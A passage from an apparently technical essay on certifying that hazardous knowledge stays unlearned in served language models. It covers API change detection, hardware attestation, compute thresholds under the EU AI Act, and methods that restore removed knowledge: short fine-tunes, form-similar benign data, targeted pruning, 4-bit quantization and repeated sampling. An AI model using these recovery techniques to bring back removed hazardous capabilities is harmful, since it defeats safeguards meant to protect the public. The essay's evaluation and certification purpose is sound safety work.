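| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Two of the 37 changes also appeared on the paid version of the same endpoint, so the number of separate events is slightly smaller. Open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed, accounted for 34. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At the overall rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, so the absence of any is probably not due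 to chance. One of those endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, has a date in its name, which implies a fixed version, and it seems to have stayed fixed at least during those months.

The border-input study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year, though the period was short and the endpoints and thresholds were different. One change appears in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the redirect silent despite the announcement, because software written for the old model kept receiving answers. A certificate for the old model would not have covered the model those customers were now using.

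If every detected change voided a certificate, certificates would last about fourteen months on average at 0.86 changes a year, and less than six months at Fireworks. The real interval between changes is probably shorter, because the 12-deviation threshold filters out small changes.

### The limits of an alarm

Many of these alarms probably had nothing to do with the model's knowledge. On one Chutes endpoint, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer (the software that converts between text and tokens). In December 2025 Stability Monitor raised an alarm about a model served by Parasail, and the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that a missing space at the start of each answer was enough to make the MMD test flag a Hugging Face service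 every time. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the service in only about a fifth of trials.

The size of the difference also doesn't show how much the model's abilities have changed. Gao and colleagues compared providers' answers to programming problems and found that the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. None of these methods tests for the removed knowledge. An alarm on Tern-7B's chat service would be the same whether the model had relearned virology or moved to a new server. The examiner would still have to ask the model the virology questions again and repeat the recovery test. Chauvin and colleagues intend their method to be used this way, as a cheap trigger for closer investigation.

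A test that finds no change is also weak evidence that the model is the same. Tests can miss 8-bit rounding, light LoRA updates, and changes that affect only some requests. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, when one answer in five came from an 8-bit version of the model, the MMD test flagged the mixture no more often than chance. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault also affected only a minority of requests. A provider may also be able to hide a substitution deliberately.

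A change alarm is close to useless on some services because the examiner cannot tell an update from the usual variation. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra registered as a change, while the same model at Moonshot, its developer, was completely stable.

### Attestation by the provider's hardware

Alternatively, the provider can prove what it is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. In a process called attestation, a customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips extend the protection to the GPU, where most of a language model's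 computation happens.

The signed fingerprint identifies the software loaded at launch, so the weights must be identified separately. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server software is open source and the weights stay secret. The server hashes the weight file while loading it and includes the hash in the signed evidence. An auditor has already run a benchmark on the same file inside a protected machine, and a certificate links the hash to the score. The paper's example benchmark tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, but Tern-7B's virology questions would work just as well. Customers could then check that the model answering them was loaded from the certified file. They could also tell whether the weights or the server software had changed, since each alters a different part of the evidence.

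Confidential computing now causes little slowdown for most uses. On an Nvidia H100 chip, Cai and colleagues measured a 2.9% loss of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with only one. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports losses on the newer B200 of about 1–3% when the software is well configured and 30–40% with standard settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a stake in the technology, and they measured neither its security nor the time attestation takes. Training on eight chips ran 10–13% slower, which suggests how much a protected machine would slow a recovery test that uses fine-tuning. Hosts that often swap models may lose more speed, according to earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

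Cryptographic proofs could do the same job without special hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Attestation also has weaknesses. Outsiders must trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider, and attackers can sometimes infer protected data from side effects such as timing. Each security patch to the server software produces a new fingerprint, so someone has to maintain the list of acceptable ones. Faulty software can also have a valid fingerprint, as the code with Anthropic's token-selection change would have.

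The biggest gap is the adoption of attestation. Apple already combines it with published software images in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests on its own servers. But *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that customers cannot turn on the protection or check the evidence unless the provider lets them. A certifier has more leverage than a single customer because it can refuse to certify a served model whose provider will not attest to it.

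## Further training, and why compute thresholds miss it

A change alarm or an attested fingerprint can show that a model's weights have changed. The usual cause is fine-tuning, which owners do routinely, so a certifier needs to know how much further training a removal can withstand. In recent experiments, removals often withstood very little. How much they withstand depends mostly on what the new training data contains and how the owner removed the knowledge. The amount of computation, which the European Commission uses to decide when a modified model has a new provider, is a poor guide.

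### Why a little training can be enough

Most unlearning methods change a finished model as little as possible, because its owner wants to keep its other abilities. A standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. RMU's training pushes the states for hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps the states for ordinary text where they were. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. In the paper's experiments, the training altered parts of only three layers. The other layers may well hold everything they held before, in which case further training only has to remove the noise.

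A newer method, K-FADE, makes the smallness of the change an explicit goal. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, update the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

where $L_F$ rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set, $\eta$ is the step size, and $G$ measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's output on text it should still handle. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ steers the update away from changes that would do damage elsewhere. Eight such steps took Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 64.3% to 30.1% on the WMDP benchmark's biology questions and from 44.7% to 27.7% on its cybersecurity questions. MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. This is good engineering, but an update that barely disturbs the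 rest of the model may also be an easy one to reverse.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) tested eight unlearning methods and found that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art ones within 16 steps. It also found that the success of attacks on the weights gives a conservative estimate of how well new prompt-based attacks will work. A recovery test is therefore informative even about a model whose weights never leave the owner's servers.

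### Training on the removed material

Dang and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B together, using a close relative of RMU. The biology score fell from 63.9% to 26.8%, which is near chance. They then fine-tuned the model on five passages from the biology forget set, going through them three times (15,000 tokens at most), and the score rose to 59.0%. Five passages can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the model.

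Another version pushed the internal states towards a direction associated with truthful answers instead of a random one. It still scored 25.3% after the same five passages, but its MMLU score dropped by more than seven points, so the training may have damaged it. But a direct edit to the weights, with no training, brought this version back to 62.8%, so the knowledge was still there.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, also tested a model that never had the knowledge, as a fair recovery test requires. They use TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and compare unlearned models with one trained only on the authors to be kept. Their measure is extraction strength,

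$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the correct answer and $k$ is how much of it the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. A value near 1 means that the model needs almost no help. After unlearning, each model got one pass through a further set of training data: questions about the retained authors, questions about the forgotten authors, or both. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the extraction strength for the forgotten authors was:

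| Method | Before further training | After retained data | After forget data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

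The model that had never seen the forgotten authors learned almost nothing about them from one pass over the data. The RMU model rose from 0.105 to 0.742 on the same data, so it was recovering old knowledge. Training on the forget data alone had less effect than training on the combination, but that run was also the shortest, at about 50 steps.

The column for retained data is more worrying for a certificate, because training on those questions raised the RMU model's score to 0.412 even though they contain nothing about the forgotten authors. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the same training raised the score only from 0.054 to 0.123, so a result for one model size can't be assumed to hold for another. Training the larger model on both kinds of data raised its score to 0.755.

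### Harmless data that restores it anyway

One possible reason why retained data works is that questions about the other authors have the same form as the forgotten ones. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests this directly. From a model trained on TOFU, the researchers removed ten authors and then tried to bring back their full names with two harmless datasets. One asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. The similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

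$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ counts the single-character edits that turn one into the other. The questions about different authors scored 0.45 against the forgotten ones, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

In every comparison, training on questions with the same form as the forgotten ones restored more of the forgotten material than training on other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, questions about the same authors never brought a name back, even though their answers can contain the name. Questions asking for other authors' names brought names back within a few updates. The researchers' explanation is that the gradients are similar, so training on sentences of the same form moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training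 on the forgotten sentences would.

Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark concluded that how much removed knowledge returns depends on how close the new training data is to the removed topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR trained for a fixed number of passes, so its larger datasets got more updates, and that recovery often peaks partway through a run. When runs had equal numbers of steps and were compared by their peak recovery, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry Potter. A recovery test that measures only at the end of training could therefore pass a model that had recovered the knowledge and lost it again.

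Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the removal more resistant, so an examiner could reasonably ask whether the owner did this.

For hazardous biology, the topic of the training data clearly matters. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned copies of Zephyr-7B for 200 steps, with eight passages per step. Papers on harmless biology and virology restored nearly all of the score. Tern-7B's owner wants to train the model on medical conversations for a clinic. That would be roughly the same kind of data, and none of it would have to be dangerous.

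Training on one subject can also restore knowledge of another. Five cybersecurity passages raised the biology score of Dang and colleagues' basic version from 26.8% to 58.1%, nearly as much as five biology passages did. Biology passages raised the cybersecurity score from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% for the original model. The owner had in effect used the same noise to hide both subjects, and removing it for one probably removed it for the other. A screen that searched new training data for virology terms would have missed the cybersecurity passages.

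Studies conflict on whether training on unrelated text restores removed knowledge. McKinney and colleagues trained on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the models unlearned with RMU and ELM (a method that steers the model towards harmless, fluent text) returned to their original biology scores. Models unlearned with K-FADE resisted this training best. Dang and colleagues also trained on Wikitext, using up to 1,000 samples, and recovered none of the removed knowledge.

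The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference. McKinney and colleagues' run used 1,600 passages, and Dang and colleagues' largest run went through its 1,000 samples three times. But McKinney and colleagues updated all the weights, while Dang and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on, and the two groups attacked different unlearning methods. Until someone runs both kinds of training on the same unlearned models, an examiner has no good basis for exempting a fine-tune because its data is unrelated.

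### Predicting which removals will hold

One proposed way to predict how fragile a removal is, before any fine-tuning, is to measure the distance between the original and unlearned weights. The theory is that knowledge is harder to restore when the weights have moved further. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues object that distance ignores which weights moved. They added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model until it had moved nearly as far as their own unlearned version, but its cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Further training restored nothing because the noise had removed so little knowledge, yet a distance measure would have rated the model as robust.

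Their alternative is the forget-retain alignment gap. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$ within a layer, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical strength of that input on forget and retain data. The weight's importance to each is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the gap is $\cos(F,D) - \cos(R,D)$. It is high when unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forgotten material and left alone those that matter for everything else.

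The content of training data can matter more than its volume because, in a linear layer, the correction to $W_{ij}$ is proportional to the input $x_j$. If the new data never activates that input, the weight stays the same however long training runs, but a few steps may be enough to move it if the data does. This is a first-order argument, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues note that it weakens when the training data includes forgotten material.

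Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between the gap and the amount of knowledge recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Negative values mean that higher scores went with less recovery. Without the group's own pruning method, which it designed on the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. For a 1-billion-parameter model, computing the gap takes 25 seconds, while the shortest recovery run takes about half an hour.

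I would not let the gap replace the recovery test, though. <br>

The gap separates pruning from the other methods well but ranks the others only coarsely because they all score close to zero. A good gap score doesn't show that the removal was thorough. On the 14-billion-parameter model, pruning held the cybersecurity score steady through further training (42.9% before and 41.7% after). But both scores were far above the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU had fallen from 78.8% to 66.8%.

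### Knowledge the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data before training. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what existing defences applied after training could withstand. The filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

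The result fits the explanation above, since these models had no hidden knowledge that a few steps of training could uncover. But an owner has to filter before training, and so can't use the method on a finished model. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

Tern-7B passed a recovery test of 500 training steps on virology texts. The versions of Zephyr-7B that McKinney and colleagues tested would have failed it, while a filtered model would have a good chance of passing. A certificate should record how the owner removed the knowledge as well as the score, because a score of 26% can be stable in one model but last less than an afternoon of further training in another.

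### The one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative criterion for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model poses systemic risk under the Act, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise.

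The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the Act and are not legally binding. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first.

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and about four on the way back, when training works out the corrections. Suppose Tern-7B's owner trained it on 2 trillion tokens. That took $6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and a third of it is $2.8 \times 10^{22}$. The table shows how the fine-tuning budgets above would compare with that line if someone applied them to Tern-7B:

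| Fine-tuning run | Tokens | Operations | Times below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages, three times each | 15,360 at most | $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 43 million |
| 200 steps of eight passages | 819,200 | $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 800,000 |
| The longest run in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 2,200 |

The second row assumes 512 tokens per passage, the length McKinney and colleagues used for unlearning. With 2,048 tokens, the run would still be about 200,000 times too small to reach the threshold. At the original pace, it would have to continue for about 163 million steps to get there.

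The fixed values make little difference. Tern-7B falls just short of $10^{23}$ operations, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, so the rule might not cover it. For a model exactly at that threshold, the threshold for further training would be $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, and the ratios would be slightly larger.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. To catch the 200-step run, it would have to fall from a third of the original compute to about 0.00004%, and almost any fine-tune would then exceed it. The formula also has no term for the content of the data, the choice of layers or the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Two runs with the same compute can therefore have very different effects on removed knowledge. The Commission designed its criterion to allocate legal duties, and it may be reasonable for that purpose, but a certifier can't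 use it to determine whether a removal has survived.

### The case for exempting small fine-tunes

An owner might reply that most small fine-tunes restore nothing, so a rule triggered by all of them would obstruct ordinary maintenance for no benefit. Some of the evidence supports this. Fine-tuning on Wikitext restored nothing in Dang and colleagues' models, fine-tuning on questions about the same ten authors often failed to bring back their names, and a filtered model can undergo a lot of training without recovering anything.

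But nobody has measured what share of real fine-tunes restores removed knowledge, and the experiments can't be used to estimate it because researchers chose the data to test recovery. Even if the share were low, the owner would need a way to identify the dangerous runs in advance. A run's size doesn't identify them, and screening by topic misses both the cybersecurity passages and the questions that resemble the forget set only in form.

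Checking a model after further training is fairly quick. The shortest recovery run that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues report takes about half an hour for a 1-billion-parameter model and over an hour for a 14-billion-parameter model. An owner who has just fine-tuned a model can usually spare that time, so suspending the certificate until a re-test is a more sensible default than voiding it or ignoring the change.

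A narrower exemption could rest on what the examiner tested. If a model withstood 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text, a 200-step fine-tune on customer-service conversations is a small risk, and the certificate could carry over. The exemption would have to count all training since the certified checkpoint, because an owner could otherwise split a long run into many short ones. It would also have to state how the examiner trained the model, because two groups got opposite results from the same Wikipedia text.

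### Re-applying the unlearning update

McKinney and colleagues suggest repairing the model after each fine-tune. The owner saves the difference between the weights before and after unlearning and adds it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Adding the difference is a single step that takes almost no compute. It lowered the biology score again even in models trained on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an API could add the difference automatically before serving each fine-tuned model.

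The repair works only while the company controls the weights. Someone who has downloaded Tern-7B has no reason to add the difference, and can fine-tune again if the owner has already added it. The repair's effect on the new skill also needs checking. The K-FADE model produced meaningless fragments when asked how a virus enters a host cell, which would be a serious fault in a clinic assistant.

The repaired model is also a new set of weights that no examiner has tested. Re-applying the update suppresses the knowledge again, but there is little reason to think it removes the knowledge, since the same update failed to withstand 200 steps of training the first time. Re-applying it could support a limited certificate for a hosted model, covering only what users can obtain through prompts, if the owner repeats the forget-set questions after each repair. It could not preserve a certificate like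 Tern-7B's, which requires the model to pass a recovery test.

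## Compression, number format and sampling

A served model can also change without more training. Hosts quantize the weights (round them to fewer bits) and prune the model (delete weights that seem to matter little). They also replace the inference software and the chips, and adjust the rule that picks each next token. None of these steps adds knowledge, but quantization has repeatedly brought removed knowledge back.

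### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization software typically takes a block of weights and divides their range into equal steps. With $N$ bits per weight, the step $\Delta$ and the rounded weight $Q(w)$ are

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}, \qquad Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. The 4-bit step is then 0.8/8 = 0.1, and every weight from 0.15 up to 0.25 becomes 0.2. One weight in the block was 0.230 in the original model, and unlearning moved it to 0.236. The two values differ in 16 bits, but 4-bit rounding turns both into 0.2, so the rounded weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. The 8-bit step is only 0.8/128 = 0.00625, so the original weight becomes 0.23125 and the unlearned one 0.2375, which are still different.

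A shift smaller than the step matters only if it moves the weight across the boundary between two intervals. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, the probability of crossing is the shift divided by the step, which is 6% at 4 bits and 96% at 8 bits in this example. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly explains that if enough weights stay in their old intervals, the compressed unlearned model is practically the same as the compressed original.

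Low learning rates help keep the weight changes from unlearning small. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and Harry Potter novels, uses a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Meta trained Llama 3 8B at a peak rate thirty times higher.

Rounding intervals probably explain only part of the failure. The 6% of weights that cross a boundary jump by a full step, nearly 17 times the intended shift, so rounding makes the update coarser and noisier but leaves the average shift over many weights about the same. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failure to sharp directions specific to the forgotten material, where a little noise in the weights is enough to reverse the forgetting.

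### What 4-bit rounding restored

Zhang and colleagues unlearned the MUSE material with six methods and then rounded the models to 8 and 4 bits. Four of the methods included a safeguard for the model's other abilities, either further training on retained data (GDR) or a penalty for departing from the original model's output on that data (KLR). Models unlearned with these four retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the text of the Harry Potter novels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

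| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimization + GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference optimization + KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding barely changed the retrained model's score, so the recited text must have come from knowledge that unlearning left in the other models. The 8-bit results are close to full precision, as expected with a smaller rounding step.

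Compression also repaired the damage that unlearning had done to retained material, even though rounding normally makes a model slightly worse. On the news articles, gradient ascent with KLR had lowered the score for retained material to 23.1. After 4-bit rounding, the score was 45.8, close to the compressed original model's 48.2.

GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, use sample text to reduce rounding error, but on the news articles they restored about as much knowledge as plain rounding did. Gradient ascent without a safeguard appeared immune to this recovery only because it had destroyed the model, which scored zero on the retained material too.

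### Unlearning that resists rounding

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which was to raise the learning rate but update only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. For negative preference optimization with GDR, this lowered the 4-bit recitation score from 66.0 to 0.0. However, one model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

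Several groups have since reported better results:

- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts the whole unlearning update into a LoRA add-on, so that the update is large enough to survive. On Llama-2-7B at 4 bits, scores for the forgotten material stayed near zero. The score for retained book material, using negative preference optimization with GDR, was 58.10, against 50.17 with ordinary fine-tuning.
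- *KUDA* (2026) applied Zhang and colleagues' procedure to its own method. It found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE or on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, though 4-bit rounding cost some general ability.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. On the novels, both forget scores fell slightly. On the news articles, recitation rose by 4.69 points to 5.79, and the score on questions about the content rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. Zhang and colleagues' retrained model scored 36.0 on such questions at 4 bits, so this may not be a leak at all.

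The September 2026 study that attributed the problem to sharp directions also proposes a method that steers unlearning towards flatter regions, where noise has less effect. It reports that this method makes forgetting much more robust on MUSE, with comparable general ability.

The 4-bit failure is therefore avoidable. But the evidence comes mostly from developers testing their own methods on one benchmark, and a certifier can't assume that an owner used a resistant method. Rounding is also an easy test for a removal to pass. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* notes that quantization is one of the easiest attacks because it needs no special prompts, access to the training process or further optimisation. A model could pass a 4-bit test and still relearn all the removed knowledge after a short fine-tune.

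### Pruning

Deleting carefully chosen weights can also reverse unlearning. Dang and colleagues estimated each weight's influence on forgetting and on ordinary text in their unlearned Zephyr-7B. They deleted weights that ranked near the top (at most the top 7.5%) for forgetting but not for ordinary text. The biology score rose from 26.8% to 57.2%, most of the way to the original model's 63.9%, and the score on MMLU, the general exam, barely changed.

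This was a deliberate attack, in which the researchers used samples from the forget set to choose the weights and tried 25 combinations of thresholds to find which recovered the most. A host that prunes for speed would normally delete weights with little effect on general text, and would have no reason to look for the weights that the unlearning depends on. It might still delete some of them by accident, and Dang and colleagues' result doesn't show how likely that is. Pruning also has more settings than rounding, such as the share of weights to delete and the text used to rank them, so a test of one pruned model provides little evidence about another.

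### Answers that appear once in a hundred samples

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. An answer that is only slightly less probable than another then never appears. Chat services usually choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same answer does appear now and then. If a fraction $p$ of sampled answers contain the removed knowledge, the probability of seeing it at least once in $k$ samples is

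$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, this is 63%. A greedy test of the same model could find nothing, and a test that samples each question once has a 99% chance of finding nothing.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this on TOFU (the benchmark of invented authors), the MUSE news articles and WMDP. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers:

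$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

To estimate it, they draw $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$. If the score is simply yes or no and $c$ of the answers leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that include a leak. With 2 leaks in 200 answers, leak@10 is 9.8%. Reisizadeh and colleagues found about 200 answers per question enough for a stable estimate.

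In almost every setting, leakage rose sharply with $k$. One reason is that leakage depends largely on the first token. Greedy decoding avoids the token that begins the removed answer, but if random sampling picks it, the model completes the rest with high confidence. Unlearning methods ranked the same under greedy decoding and at the various sampling settings, so a greedy test may be enough to compare methods, but certification requires measuring how much leaks.

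One of their examples also shows why a test that takes the worst of many samples needs a control. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding but produced 669 in at least one of 64 samples. The model retrained without the article also produced 669 at least once when sampled, presumably by guessing a number near 666.

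Multiple-choice questions make guessing a much bigger problem. On Tern-7B's four-option exam, a model that knows no virology would guess the right answer to 94% of the questions at least once in ten tries. The examiner would need to ask for written answers and compare Tern-7B with a model that never had the knowledge.

The average leak rate can also mislead. A 1% average might mean that every question leaks once in a hundred samples, or that one question in a hundred leaks every time. In the second case a hundred samples reveal no more than one does, but greedy decoding would have found the leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise the whole curve with

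$$L_k = 1 - (1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where $L_1$ is the leakage from a single sample and $\gamma$ measures how quickly it grows. If $L_1$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 0.1, leakage reaches about 38% at 100 samples, well below the 63% that would apply if every question leaked equally often. A certificate could set a limit for each of the two numbers.

The same paper proposes RULE, an unlearning method that repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set. On TOFU, RULE had almost no leakage even after 128 samples. The result on MUSE was weaker, as RULE beat earlier methods for most sample counts but not all.

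### Certifying the numbers that the computer stores

Rounding causes a different problem for certificates about data, because their proofs assume exact real numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, propose ExecCert, a check on the weights just before release. The operator first sets a condition, called a contract, that the weights must meet. ExecCert certifies the weights only if it can prove that the stored numbers meet this condition after allowing for rounding errors. Otherwise the operator must repair, recompute or withhold the weights.

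ExecCert has two routes to a proof. In *native closure*, the unlearning method already has its own measure of error and a limit for it. ExecCert calculates an upper bound on that measure for the stored weights and compares the bound with the limit. In *retraining-reference verification*, the contract is a maximum distance between the stored weights $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^R$, the weights that exact retraining on the remaining data would give. For ridge regression, the exact weights satisfy $H\theta^R = B$, where $H$ and $B$ are sums computed from the remaining data. ExecCert doesn't solve this equation exactly. It uses an approximate inverse $P$ of $H$ and establishes two bounds,

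$$\lVert I - PH \rVert \le \delta < 1, \qquad \lVert P(B - H\tilde\theta) \rVert \le \rho$$

from which it follows that

$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^R \rVert \le \frac{\rho}{1-\delta}$$

$B - H\tilde\theta$ measures how far the stored weights are from satisfying the equation. Multiplying it by $P$ gives their approximate distance from the solution, and dividing by $1-\delta$ allows for the error in $P$.

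A simpler check, which tests new weights against the stored equation, can approve outputs that break the contract when a service handles many deletions. The service keeps running totals for $H$ and $B$, and each deletion adds a little rounding error to them. New weights can then solve the stored equation exactly and still be too far from solving the true one. In a stress test with 9,000 outputs and 32-bit totals, the simpler check approved 1,703 outputs that broke the contract. ExecCert approved none of those, but on its first attempt it failed to certify about a third of the 7,293 outputs that met the contract. With 64-bit totals, all 9,000 met the contract and passed.

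ExecCert also changed some decisions when Zhao and colleagues applied it to four published unlearning methods. One of them, Newton-update removal, makes low-compute corrections until its error budget runs out and then retrains. Once ExecCert counted the rounding errors, retraining came two requests earlier in one run, four earlier in another and at the same point in a third. For ScaleGUN, a method for graph data, all 15 certificates for low-compute updates remained valid. CEU, another graph method, had a median output error of 8.9%, above the 0.1% contract limit that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance.

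The number format alone can make a contract impossible to meet. In one test with a 0.1% limit, no set of weights stored in BF16 could satisfy the contract, but weights stored in FP16, which takes the same amount of space, could. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits, so rounding can shift a number by up to about 0.4%, compared with about 0.05% for FP16. Under ExecCert, weights saved in a new format count as a new candidate and need a new check.

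The largest system in these tests used a language model with 3 billion parameters, but its weights stayed frozen, and ExecCert certified only a small classifier on top with 3,073 parameters. ExecCert's records grow with the square of that count, and Zhao and colleagues say the approach doesn't scale to larger trainable parts. Closeness to a retrained model also doesn't establish that the system has forgotten a subject. ExecCert could not certify Tern-7B's virology removal, but its rule that every re-encoded file needs its own check would be sensible there too.

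### Testing the supported formats in advance

Number formats are easy to test in advance because a host supports only a few of them, and each conversion produces a fixed file that a hash can identify. Tern-7B's examiner could test 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions on the day of certification and list their hashes. If all three pass the virology questions and the recovery test, a host can switch between them and keep the certificate. Switching to an unlisted file suspends the certificate until someone tests that file. This applies even to a 4-bit file made with different software or sample text, although Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it would behave much like the tested one.

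Testing three files instead of one would wrongly fail few honest owners, because a model that only guesses would reach the 30% limit on 1,000 four-choice questions in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

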